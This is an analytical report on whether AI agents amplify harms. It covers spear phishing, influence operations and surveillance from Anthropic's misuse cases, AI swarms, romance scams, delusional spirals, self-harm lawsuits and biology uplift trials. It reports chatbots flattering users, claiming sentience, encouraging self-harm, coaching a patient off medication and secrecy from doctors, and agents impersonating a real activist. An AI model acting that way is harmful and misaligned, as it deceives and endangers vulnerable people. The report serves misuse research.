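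An experiment with 101 participants found much higher click rates. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of the control group clicked, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails made with human help. With about 25 people per group, the true rate behind a result of 54% could be from about 34% to 74%. The experiment is good evidence that the automated emails beat the control emails, but it is too small to show that they matched the experts' emails or that human help made no difference.

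Older people may be at particular risk, though there is little evidence on them. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that AI-written emails deceived 11% of 108 older volunteers.

Only one set of results covers both single responses and agents, and it comes from a company that sells phishing training. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) reports that in 2023, 2.9% of users failed a test with AI emails written from a single prompt, compared with 4.2% for emails by people. Hoxhunt later switched to AI agents, and by March 2025 the failure rate was 2.78% for AI emails and 2.25% for emails by people. But Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) observes that the AI rate had not passed its 2023 level. AI took the lead because trained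 users had become much better at spotting emails by people. The models had also improved since 2023, so these figures are not enough to separate the effect of agency from the effect of better writing.

Phishing therefore looks agentic but doesn't require multi-step agency when the criminal wants clicks from thousands of employees within a week. What the criminal does after the click may require it.

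### Why repetition is not agency

Failures matter much less when attempts are independent than they did in the invented 30-step operation. If each of n messages succeeds with probability p, the expected number of successes is np, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If each message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, 10,000 messages should succeed about ten times, and the chance that they all fail is less than 1 in 20,000.

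Repetition also reduces the value of a better message. At the average rates in Czybik and colleagues' table, an attacker who needs just one click in an organisation has a 95% chance of getting it with 29 personalised AI emails or 80 generic ones, and sending the extra 51 costs almost nothing. This calculation assumes that recipients act independently, so it fails if the first person to notice the attack warns everyone else.

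In a Kenyan operation, GTG-54004, one person repeatedly gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags, and asked for batches of exactly 50 posts that would look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many posts praised a cabinet secretary for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart. The person also used the same template to advertise shops. The person decided the political message before Claude wrote anything, and Anthropic describes no step in which reactions to one batch influenced the next.

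Anthropic concluded that the posts had not reached or influenced any real people. It placed the operation in the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads beyond where it starts. More posts of the same kind would probably have made little difference, because the operation lacked an audience.

Surveillance can do harm without reaching an audience. In the GTG-54009 case, someone working for or on behalf of a commercial intelligence vendor, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time. Claude returned each author's likely location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating. The vendor's platform sorted Iranians abroad into supporters and opponents of their government. Anthropic banned the account while the project was still a pilot, and found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages of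 the vendor's surveillance system against real targets.

Claude could analyse each batch without knowing about the others. A program could collect the posts, send them to the model and save the answers in a database, so the model needed no agency. The people doing the surveillance could still benefit greatly. In another case, an Iranian unit used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of posts and pick 39 opposition accounts to monitor. At 30 seconds per post, a person would need 2,500 hours to read 300,000 posts, which is more than a year of full-time work.

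Repeating a task thousands of times also multiplies the mistakes. If a model wrongly labelled 1% of 100,000 people as opponents of a government, 1,000 people could come under suspicion for views they don't hold. Checking the labels would take up the human time the operator was trying to save.

A repeated process can run for weeks without supervision and still not be an agent. In Bangladesh, the operator of GTG-54006 wrote a program that prompted Claude for 15 invented headlines, 3 full stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. The known output, at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, amounts to about 100 batches. Another script scheduled the resulting videos on YouTube well in advance. Anthropic fairly describes the operation as semi-autonomous, but ordinary software kept it running.

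### A network whose agents had memory

Anthropic also found an influence operation, GTG-84006, that did use agents. It linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement. At least four people involved worked for media outlets of the movement's political wing, although Anthropic couldn't verify how much central control there was.

The operators shared an AI agent platform built on Claude. Each workspace had long-term memory files with approved sources, forbidden words, rules for managing accounts and advice on avoiding detection. One operator added the movement's founding doctrine for the others to reuse. With these files, the agent could keep producing content without a person directing every session, though a committee still had to approve material.

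Most intrusively, the operators had the agent impersonate a real activist. It read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, copied his style and held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know that AI was involved. The operation also analysed 51,944 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. On one occasion, the impersonating accounts sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

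Each operator could have pasted the rules and the doctrine into a chat from a shared document. A database could have stored the old messages, and the contacts' replies could have prompted the next response, much as they did in the GTG-15001 dating apps. The memory files did make the work more consistent and saved the operators from repeating instructions. They may also have let less experienced staff follow a method that someone else had worked out.

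For an organisation with paid staff trying to deceive a few dozen people over several months, agency therefore amplified the harm at most. Human relays could have handled that many conversations, although they would have needed to know the activist's opinions and habits well. This conclusion would be less certain for one person trying to impersonate hundreds of activists in the same week.

Comparing this network with other operations in Anthropic's report gives little sign that agency increased reach.

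| Operation | What Claude did | Where the content went | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts (GTG-54004) | Wrote batches of 50 posts | Accounts on one platform | One |
| Paid influence on six continents (GTG-54002) | Wrote and rewrote articles in a fixed pipeline | About 70 fake news sites and linked accounts | Two |
| MEK-linked network (GTG-84006) | Worked as a shared agent with memory | The network's own media and accounts | Two |
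| Bangladeshi fake news (GTG-54006) | Wrote scripted batches | Videos on several platforms | Three |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic (GTG-04001) | Wrote scripts and posts for a human operator | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |

The operation with the highest rating had a radio station. Anthropic likewise notes that, across its cases, the widest genuine reach came through state media. Five selected cases can't settle the matter, particularly since Anthropic stopped some operations early and couldn't confirm how many real people had engaged with the MEK-linked accounts. The Bangladeshi operation's higher rating also reflects the number of platforms, and Anthropic found no evidence that the operation reached a wider audience.

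Reach is also a poor measure of the harm the impersonation could do. A false headline has to reach many people to sway public opinion, but an Iranian dissident who confides in a fake friend could be in danger even if no one else sees the conversation.

### The argument about AI swarms

Some researchers expect agents to change influence operations much more than these cases suggest. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes the combination of agents and language models as a new frontier in information warfare. Its 2025 preprint defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

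Schroeder, Cha and colleagues worry most about false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what those around them seem to believe, so a thousand apparently independent accounts can be more persuasive than one account posting a thousand times. The Kenyan operator was already trying to create this effect with 50 varied posts. A swarm could also answer people who disagreed, find out which communities were receptive, drop messages that failed and stay in a community for months. The researchers say the harms that might follow depend on how platforms are designed and what they reward.

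Schroeder, Cha and colleagues compare this with Russia's Internet Research Agency, which used human-run accounts on Twitter in 2016. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They cite it as an example of how cost and slow adaptation limit human operators. A sceptic could take it as evidence that the bottleneck is finding a receptive audience, so cheaper posts would help very little. An agent that could win followers by itself would address that bottleneck directly.

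In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence in October that fully autonomous swarms were running large influence operations. They expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. They don't count a large volume of AI-written content, or a set of accounts reposting messages on a schedule, as a swarm.

They propose four levels instead, and consider the highest speculative. At the lowest level, people use AI to write content. At the second, people direct coordinated fake personas. At the third, agents change their messages or targets in response to reactions, with less supervision. At the highest, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The Kenyan operation belongs at the lowest level. The MEK-linked network had lasting identities, memory and live replies, which puts it at the second level and perhaps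 partly at the third. However, Anthropic's account doesn't show agents choosing new targets because an earlier approach failed.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) reports the best experimental evidence, a simulation in which 10 AI agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag to 40 other agents that stood in for ordinary users. When the promoters knew only their goal, the ordinary users re-shared each of their posts 0.75 times on average. This rose to 1.02 when the promoters also knew who their teammates were, and to 1.19 when they also met regularly to review results and vote on strategy. Comments stayed at about 0.33 per post, and the audience became no more diverse.

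More than half of the gain in re-shares came from telling the agents who their teammates were, and the operator of an ordinary bot network can also supply a list of names. All the promoters were agents with memory, so the simulation can't show how much better they did than accounts posting on a schedule would have. Orlando and colleagues ran each version only three times, and the agents didn't have to persuade any real people.

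There is commercial interest in deploying AI bot swarms. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, who co-wrote the *Science* article, points to leaked documents about GoLaxy, a system for harvesting data and running AI personas. Another company, Doublespeed, advertises the ability to control thousands of social media accounts. These are good reasons to expect attempts, but a sales pitch is weak evidence that the product can change anyone's mind. The lack of confirmed swarms doesn't prove that none exist, since a successful one would be hard to tell from a real movement.

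Suppose a campaign wants 1,000 fake personas to post 20 replies each per day for the two weeks before an election. At two minutes per reply, this would take about 83 people working eight-hour days. A government could hire them, but a small activist group probably couldn't. The group could instead write a program that sends each discussion to a model and posts the reply, which requires no agency from the model. It would need agents only if the campaign's success depended on changing targets and tactics faster than a few people with a dashboard could. Under the substitution test, the likeliest provisional verdict for both actors is that agency would amplify the harm. A field comparison between adaptive agents and scheduled accounts would be the best way to find out by how much.

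## Harms that build up over a conversation without tools

Three months of daily messages from a stranger might persuade someone to hand over their savings, though a single message rarely would. If a model writes those messages, it only replies, while the victim keeps the conversation going by returning each day and then sends the money. Harm can also build up this way when nobody intends it, for example when a chatbot keeps agreeing with a user who is losing touch with reality.

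Harms that build up over a conversation can look like the work of an agent because they last for months and each message depends on earlier ones, but the model usually has only the information carried over from earlier messages.

### How harm accumulates in a chat

If a user claims to have discovered a new law of physics and the model plays along, it bases every later reply partly on both the claim and its own agreement. Models are also prone to sycophancy, agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. The user becomes more convinced too, because people treat agreement as evidence.

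*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and a perfectly rational user, who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. The chatbot chooses replies that support whatever the user already leans towards, and the user can grow more and more confident in a false belief. Warning the user that chatbots may be sycophantic helps only partly. A warned user quickly recognizes a chatbot that agrees too often, but a less sycophantic one can still mislead them.

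An invented example shows why the number of exchanges matters. Suppose a user gives a strange idea a 1% chance of being true, and thinks the chatbot is 1.5 times as likely to agree if the idea is true as if it is false. One agreeing reply raises the user's estimate to about 1.5%. Twelve raise it to 57%. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was true, its replies gave the user no evidence for it.

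### Romance-baiting scams

In romance-baiting, fraudsters build a friendship or romance by text over weeks or months, then persuade the victim to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Most of the insiders were low-level workers in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of whom had been trafficked.

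The researchers split the scam into first contact, trust-building and taking the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, which consist mostly of scripted conversation. Senior staff took over once a victim trusted the persona.

Many of these workers already relay messages between victims and a chatbot. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that scam workers used ChatGPT every day. The workers commonly pasted in a victim's messages and copied out a suggested reply. The researchers heard of no operation in which AI handled the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model.

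#### The seven-day trial

Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could take over the trust-building by asking volunteers to text two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an AI system built on two models from 2024 and 2025. After seven days, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human. They also trusted the AI more (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if there were no real difference).

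The result on trust is stronger than the result on compliance. In a group of 22, the compliance percentages amount to about ten people for the AI and four for the human partners. Because the same people received both requests, the strength of the evidence depends on how many installed both apps. An exact test would give a p-value of about 0.03 if everyone who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's, and 0.18 if nobody installed both. The apps also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, which people may have found more useful.

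The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so the trial doesn't show that AI outperforms experienced scammers. Another ten people enrolled but withdrew. The participants had also agreed to chat every day, whereas a real target can ignore a stranger. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than investing one's savings. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that AI can win a stranger's trust within a week, but it provides little evidence of how much money AI could steal.

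#### Whether the scam needs an agent

The AI partner was a chat model with added software that gave it a summary of each previous day and the last 20 messages. After a long silence, another part of the system used a model to judge whether the participant would welcome a message, and sent one if so. Participants sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the AI. The trial can't show how much of that share was due to the AI's wording and how much to its availability and the messages it sent after silences.

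A person could replace all of this by pasting in the history and setting a reminder. For the lone fraudster with fifty pensioners, writing to each victim for 15 minutes a day would take 12.5 hours. If a chat model cut that to five minutes each, the total would fall to about four hours. An agent would save those four hours too, so agency amplifies the trust-building stage for the lone fraudster. For a syndicate with hundreds of workers and its own software team, that stage only looks as if it needs an agent, as it did for the GTG-15001 dating apps.

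More conversation may not bring a syndicate proportionally more money. In the Myanmar division, the remaining 13% of staff had to manage the operation, run the technology, launder the proceeds and persuade victims to pay. If AI brought them a much larger number of trusting victims, the final stage could become the bottleneck.

#### Why filters missed the conversations

Gressel and colleagues also tested three content filters, which scan text for harmful material, on 250 invented romance-baiting dialogues. None correctly identified any of them. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, but every flag was a mistake, such as classifying a friendly remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. By contrast, Meta's filter caught 97.6% of dialogues from tax scams, which tend to contain threats and urgent demands.

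The filters checked one message at a time, and most messages in the trust-building stage are harmless on their own. The researchers suggest looking for patterns across the whole conversation, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. This approach could still miss the theft if a person takes over the chat before money comes up.

### What conversation adds to persuasion

The romance trial had no group that received only one message, so it can't show how much the back-and-forth contributed. Political persuasion experiments provide a better comparison. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after either talking with a model or reading a 200-word message it had written. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

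| Model | Extra attitude change from conversation | Increase over a fixed message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.94 percentage points | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 3.60 percentage points | 52% |

These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about seven points and the conversation by about ten, so a single message had roughly two-thirds of the conversation's effect.

The researchers also describe the attitude change from conversation as durable. However, the table compares opinions only immediately after the conversation or message, so it doesn't show whether the advantage of conversation lasts.

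*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. AI changed attitudes by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and stood to win up to £1,000. After the debaters had spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, the AI still led by 4.1 points.

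The AI lost its lead and only tied with the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Without the limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Its conversations stayed about the same length with the limits (6.4 turns compared with 6.5), so keeping people talking doesn't explain its advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to the amount of information the AI could provide. A person could paste in the model's long replies almost as quickly, so the model wouldn't need to be an agent to have this advantage.

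The AI in the romance trial had no such advantage, because it wrote messages of 10 to 30 words and waited before sending them. People still trusted it more than they trusted the human partners, and several praised it as attentive and positive. Winning trust may therefore depend on different strengths from winning a political argument.

Persuasion can also lead people to act. In the last of the four experiments, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

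### Delusion and self-harm after long chatbot use

Only a small share of chatbot users are in distress, but that is still a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, a group that overlaps with the other two.

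OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million. If the earlier shares still held, about 1.35 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning and 630,000 possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many would have been in distress without it and some may have found it helpful.

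#### What the chat logs contain

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 20,600 messages and 250 conversations per person. Half of the conversations had no more than about 14 messages, but the average was 82, so a minority must have been very long. These people kept returning to the chat without the chatbot needing to contact them.

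Another model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. People who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to write or receive romantic messages, so this doesn't show that the messages kept people talking.

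The researchers also hand-checked 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. The sample can't show how common such responses are among ordinary users, because it includes only people who reported harm and whose logs showed signs of delusion.

#### Whether longer conversations make models less safe

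OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline at first but eventually give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. Two months later, the company reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen to be difficult.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of length more directly. The researchers gave models real conversations from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, and scored only the model's next reply. With a short history, 30.0% of replies to users expressing suicidal thoughts failed to discourage self-harm. The share rose to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages.

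The researchers controlled for how often the same behaviour had already appeared, because a longer history might contain more bad replies for the model to copy. An extra 100 messages still increased delusional responses by about four percentage points and expressions of romance or friendship by about six. Conversation length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on help with self-harm.

Newer models often did better, but not on every measure. GPT-5.4 gave delusional responses in 15.6% of cases, compared with about 50% for the older GPT-4o. But among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romance or friendship about twice as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. The test is also partly artificial, because most of the histories contain replies from GPT-4o, and a newer model's replies might never have led the conversation to that point.

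Earlier messages can also help a model recognise danger, so longer conversations don't always weaken safeguards. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a study in which models acknowledged suicide risk more often after several disclosures, although 14% of responses still encouraged the user to keep chatting. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots with simulated teenagers, cites contrary evidence that models may become less accurate at detecting suicidal thoughts as a conversation goes on.

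#### What the lawsuits allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025. His parents' complaint, as covered in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, alleges that he started using ChatGPT for homework and gradually began to confide in it. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and validated his plans. By the family's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, and OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions by Adam.

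OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company replied that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also told PolitiFact that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats without enough context. The family's lawyer accused the company of trying to shift liability.

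Neither side's count can settle what caused the death, because the logs can't show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. Some of the 1,275 mentions of suicide could be attempts to help, since a reply that recommends a suicide hotline may also mention suicide. But 100 referrals wouldn't cancel out a reply that encouraged him.

Other plaintiffs make similar claims. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a man's suit alleging that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. This suggests that the theme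 continued across sessions, but it doesn't show who kept returning to it.

A court has grouped some of the mental health cases into one proceeding in California. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment, saying that early filings often leave out relevant facts. The claims about what ChatGPT caused remain allegations.

### What memory adds

Many chatbots have a memory feature that carries information from one chat to the next, but users can partly do this themselves. One of the 19 people in the chat-log study asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into many new conversations. Others used rituals or coded messages for the same purpose. The harm can therefore continue without a memory feature, though not everyone would do this.

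Memory may also make a chatbot more agreeable. *OP-Bench* (2026) found more deferential and agreeing language in replies when the chatbot had stored information about the user than when it did not. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases in which stored beliefs or personal details sway an answer that should not depend on them. For example, a chatbot that remembers a user's distrust of doctors might answer a factual question about a vaccine less accurately.

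Memory can preserve a correction as well as an error, so its contents make a large difference to later sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested systems that store information from past chats. With one of them, Zep, later answers to moral questions were sycophantic 24.8% of the time if the assistant had originally supported the user's mistake, and 15.7% if it had pushed back. Sycophancy fell sharply in every system when the user had also admitted the mistake.

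OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a safeguard that uses short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs to help the model recognise the risk in a request that looks innocent on its own. In internal tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The company doesn't give the rates before and after, so it's unclear how many unsafe responses remained.

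No experiment described here shows how much memory features contributed to delusion or self-harm among real users. *DelusionEval* did not test memory systems. When it replayed the old conversations to GPT-4o, the model gave delusional responses about 50% of the time, compared with 86% in the original transcripts. At least part of that gap arises because the conversations were chosen for being harmful, but the paper suggests that memory or other features of the original product may also have contributed.

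When one vulnerable user returns to a chatbot for months, the harm only looks agentic, because the chatbot needs neither tools nor persistence to cause it. The harm may still depend heavily on state.

### Which harms one answer could also cause

A harm that usually develops over a conversation may not need one.

| Harm | What one answer could do | What further exchanges add |
|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion | About two-thirds of the immediate effect | The remaining third |
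| Dangerous medical advice | All of it, if the model doesn't refuse | Chances to get past a refusal |
| Romance fraud | Make first contact | Nearly all of the trust |
| Delusion | Confirm a false belief once | Repeated confirmation and attachment |
| Self-harm | Give dangerous information or fail to suggest help | Repeated validation and weaker safeguards |

A model that first answers a medical question safely can give unsafe advice after a single follow-up. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models with simulated users who said they intended to treat themselves. Of 4,000 three-turn conversations, 2,864 contained at least one unsafe answer. In 1,789 of these, or 62%, the first answer was safe, so a test of first answers alone would have missed them. But in 1,565 of the 1,789, the second answer was unsafe, and a user might have got the same result by putting both messages into a single request.

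A lawsuit filed in October 2026 raises the same issue. Bowen Wan's parents allege that, before she died, GPT-4o made her a 25-day plan to stop taking her seizure medicine and told her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). A single answer could contain such a plan. Talking to the chatbot for longer might have made her more likely to follow it, but we can't tell that from the plan alone.

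### If the chatbot could message first or spend money

A chatbot that only replies depends on the user to keep returning, and a small increase in the daily chance that they return can matter a lot over a month. As an invented example, suppose a fraud works only if the victim replies every day for 30 days, and each day there is a 90% chance that they do. The chance of reaching day 30 is about 4%. If a well-timed message won back half of those who would have dropped out, the daily chance would rise to 95% and the chance of reaching day 30 to about 21%.

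A chatbot doesn't necessarily have to be an agent to message users first, since a scheduled program can send a daily greeting. A model that judges when someone is lonely or losing interest might be better at drawing them back. For a user with delusions, either kind of message could interrupt a break that would have helped. OpenAI's reminders to take a break during long sessions would be less useful if the chatbot later restarted the conversation.

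Access to money would make a bigger difference. In the romance trial, more than half of the participants didn't install even a free app for the AI. A victim who has to make each payment can have second thoughts, and a relative or bank may intervene. If the chatbot could spend from the victim's account, the victim would have to agree only once, when granting access. The theft would then depend on tool access, and a spending limit or a confirmation for each payment could stop much of it.

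An assistant with tools could also act on a delusion it had helped reinforce, for example by emailing a user's employer or buying equipment for an imaginary invention. This is becoming more practical. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that OpenAI began rolling out autonomous agents called Dots within ChatGPT in October.

Acting outside the chat could also prevent harm. In February 2026, OpenAI announced plans to let adults choose a trusted contact for the company to notify if the user might need support. An ordinary program could send the notification, but it would need to recognise the danger without raising so many false alarms that people turned the feature off.

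## Biological and conventional weapons: knowledge, hands and agents

Building a weapon takes many steps that depend on one another: choosing a design, obtaining materials and equipment, making the weapon, testing it and working out why it failed. The project as a whole needs state and feedback, but people can supply both in place of an AI agent. A scientist can keep a notebook, see what happens in the laboratory and describe it to a chat model.

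Relaying messages also matters less here than in work done entirely on a computer. In the invented 30-step operation, a human relay fell far behind the agent because each target took 2.5 hours. Suppose each step of a 30-step physical project takes a day in the workshop plus five minutes of passing messages to and from a model. The relaying again totals 2.5 hours, but over 30 days, so an agent that removed it would barely shorten the project.

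The step that limits people matters more. They may lack information, materials, money or hands-on skill, which researchers often call tacit knowledge because people learn it through practice and seldom write it down. One example is recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person in biology. If so, a model that answers every question correctly might still not get a novice to the end of an experiment.

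### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with the physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

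Participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would finish with AI and 12% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

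AI looked more useful for growing cells, one of the core tasks. Of the participants with AI, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because it excludes everyone who dropped out. The models were less helpful for assembling DNA, where their suggestions for sequences and supplies were often wrong. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

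The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people in the AI group had completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

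Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* treats the results of its trial as some evidence against a large effect, and as a snapshot of novices' performance at the time.

Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in text. A model can examine a photograph of an experiment, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. People who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group lost confidence that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

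The trial may understate what a practised user could do, since participants had only four hours of training with AI. It may also overstate how close a novice could get to a real weapon, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and nobody had to carry one project from beginning to end.

### Why AI helped more on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, or about 3.4 times as high.

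Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On questions about solving problems in a virology laboratory, for example, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%.

The models often did even better on their own. On one molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49%, while novices who could consult several models scored 25%. The models took that test in single responses, without tools, so the least agentic use of AI produced the best result. Zhang and colleagues think people often failed to get the models' best work, or didn't rely on it when they should have.

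Model quality explains little of the gap between the two studies, because both used models from mid-2025, including several of the same ones. The kind of task explains more, because a correct answer is enough to complete a task on a computer, but in a laboratory someone still has to carry out the steps.

A large gain in knowledge can produce a much smaller gain in success. Suppose, as an invented example, that an experiment succeeds only if a novice has a sound plan and carries it out well, and that novices carry out 10% of sound plans well. If AI raises the share of novices with sound plans from 50% to 90%, the success rate rises only from 5% to 9%. A trial would need about 630 people in each group to detect that difference reliably.

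One of the computer tasks fits this explanation. The researchers gave everyone a scientific paper containing the key method, and novices with AI scored 53%, compared with 58% for those without it. AI seems to have added little once everyone had the main source. However, the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less certain than the others.

Older studies found less uplift even in written tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. It also describes an exercise by the research organisation RAND that found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. Better models may account for the larger effect in 2026, although the tasks also differed.

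Some evidence suggests that the laboratory barrier is lower than the trial indicates. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the British government's own tests. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. The first result concerns planning, although the institute checked it in a real laboratory. The second doesn't show that AI made success more likely.

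Some researchers argue that others exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites one such analysis, which found that current models could accurately guide a user through a difficult procedure with a dangerous virus. This is important evidence about knowledge, but only a trial with people can show how often they would manage to follow the guidance.

### Advice to working scientists

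Five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report involved working scientists, some of whom apparently had the laboratories and skills that the novices lacked. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. Their research was dual-use, meaning that the same results could help someone make a medicine or a weapon. The cases are therefore evidence of how people use AI, but not of their intentions.

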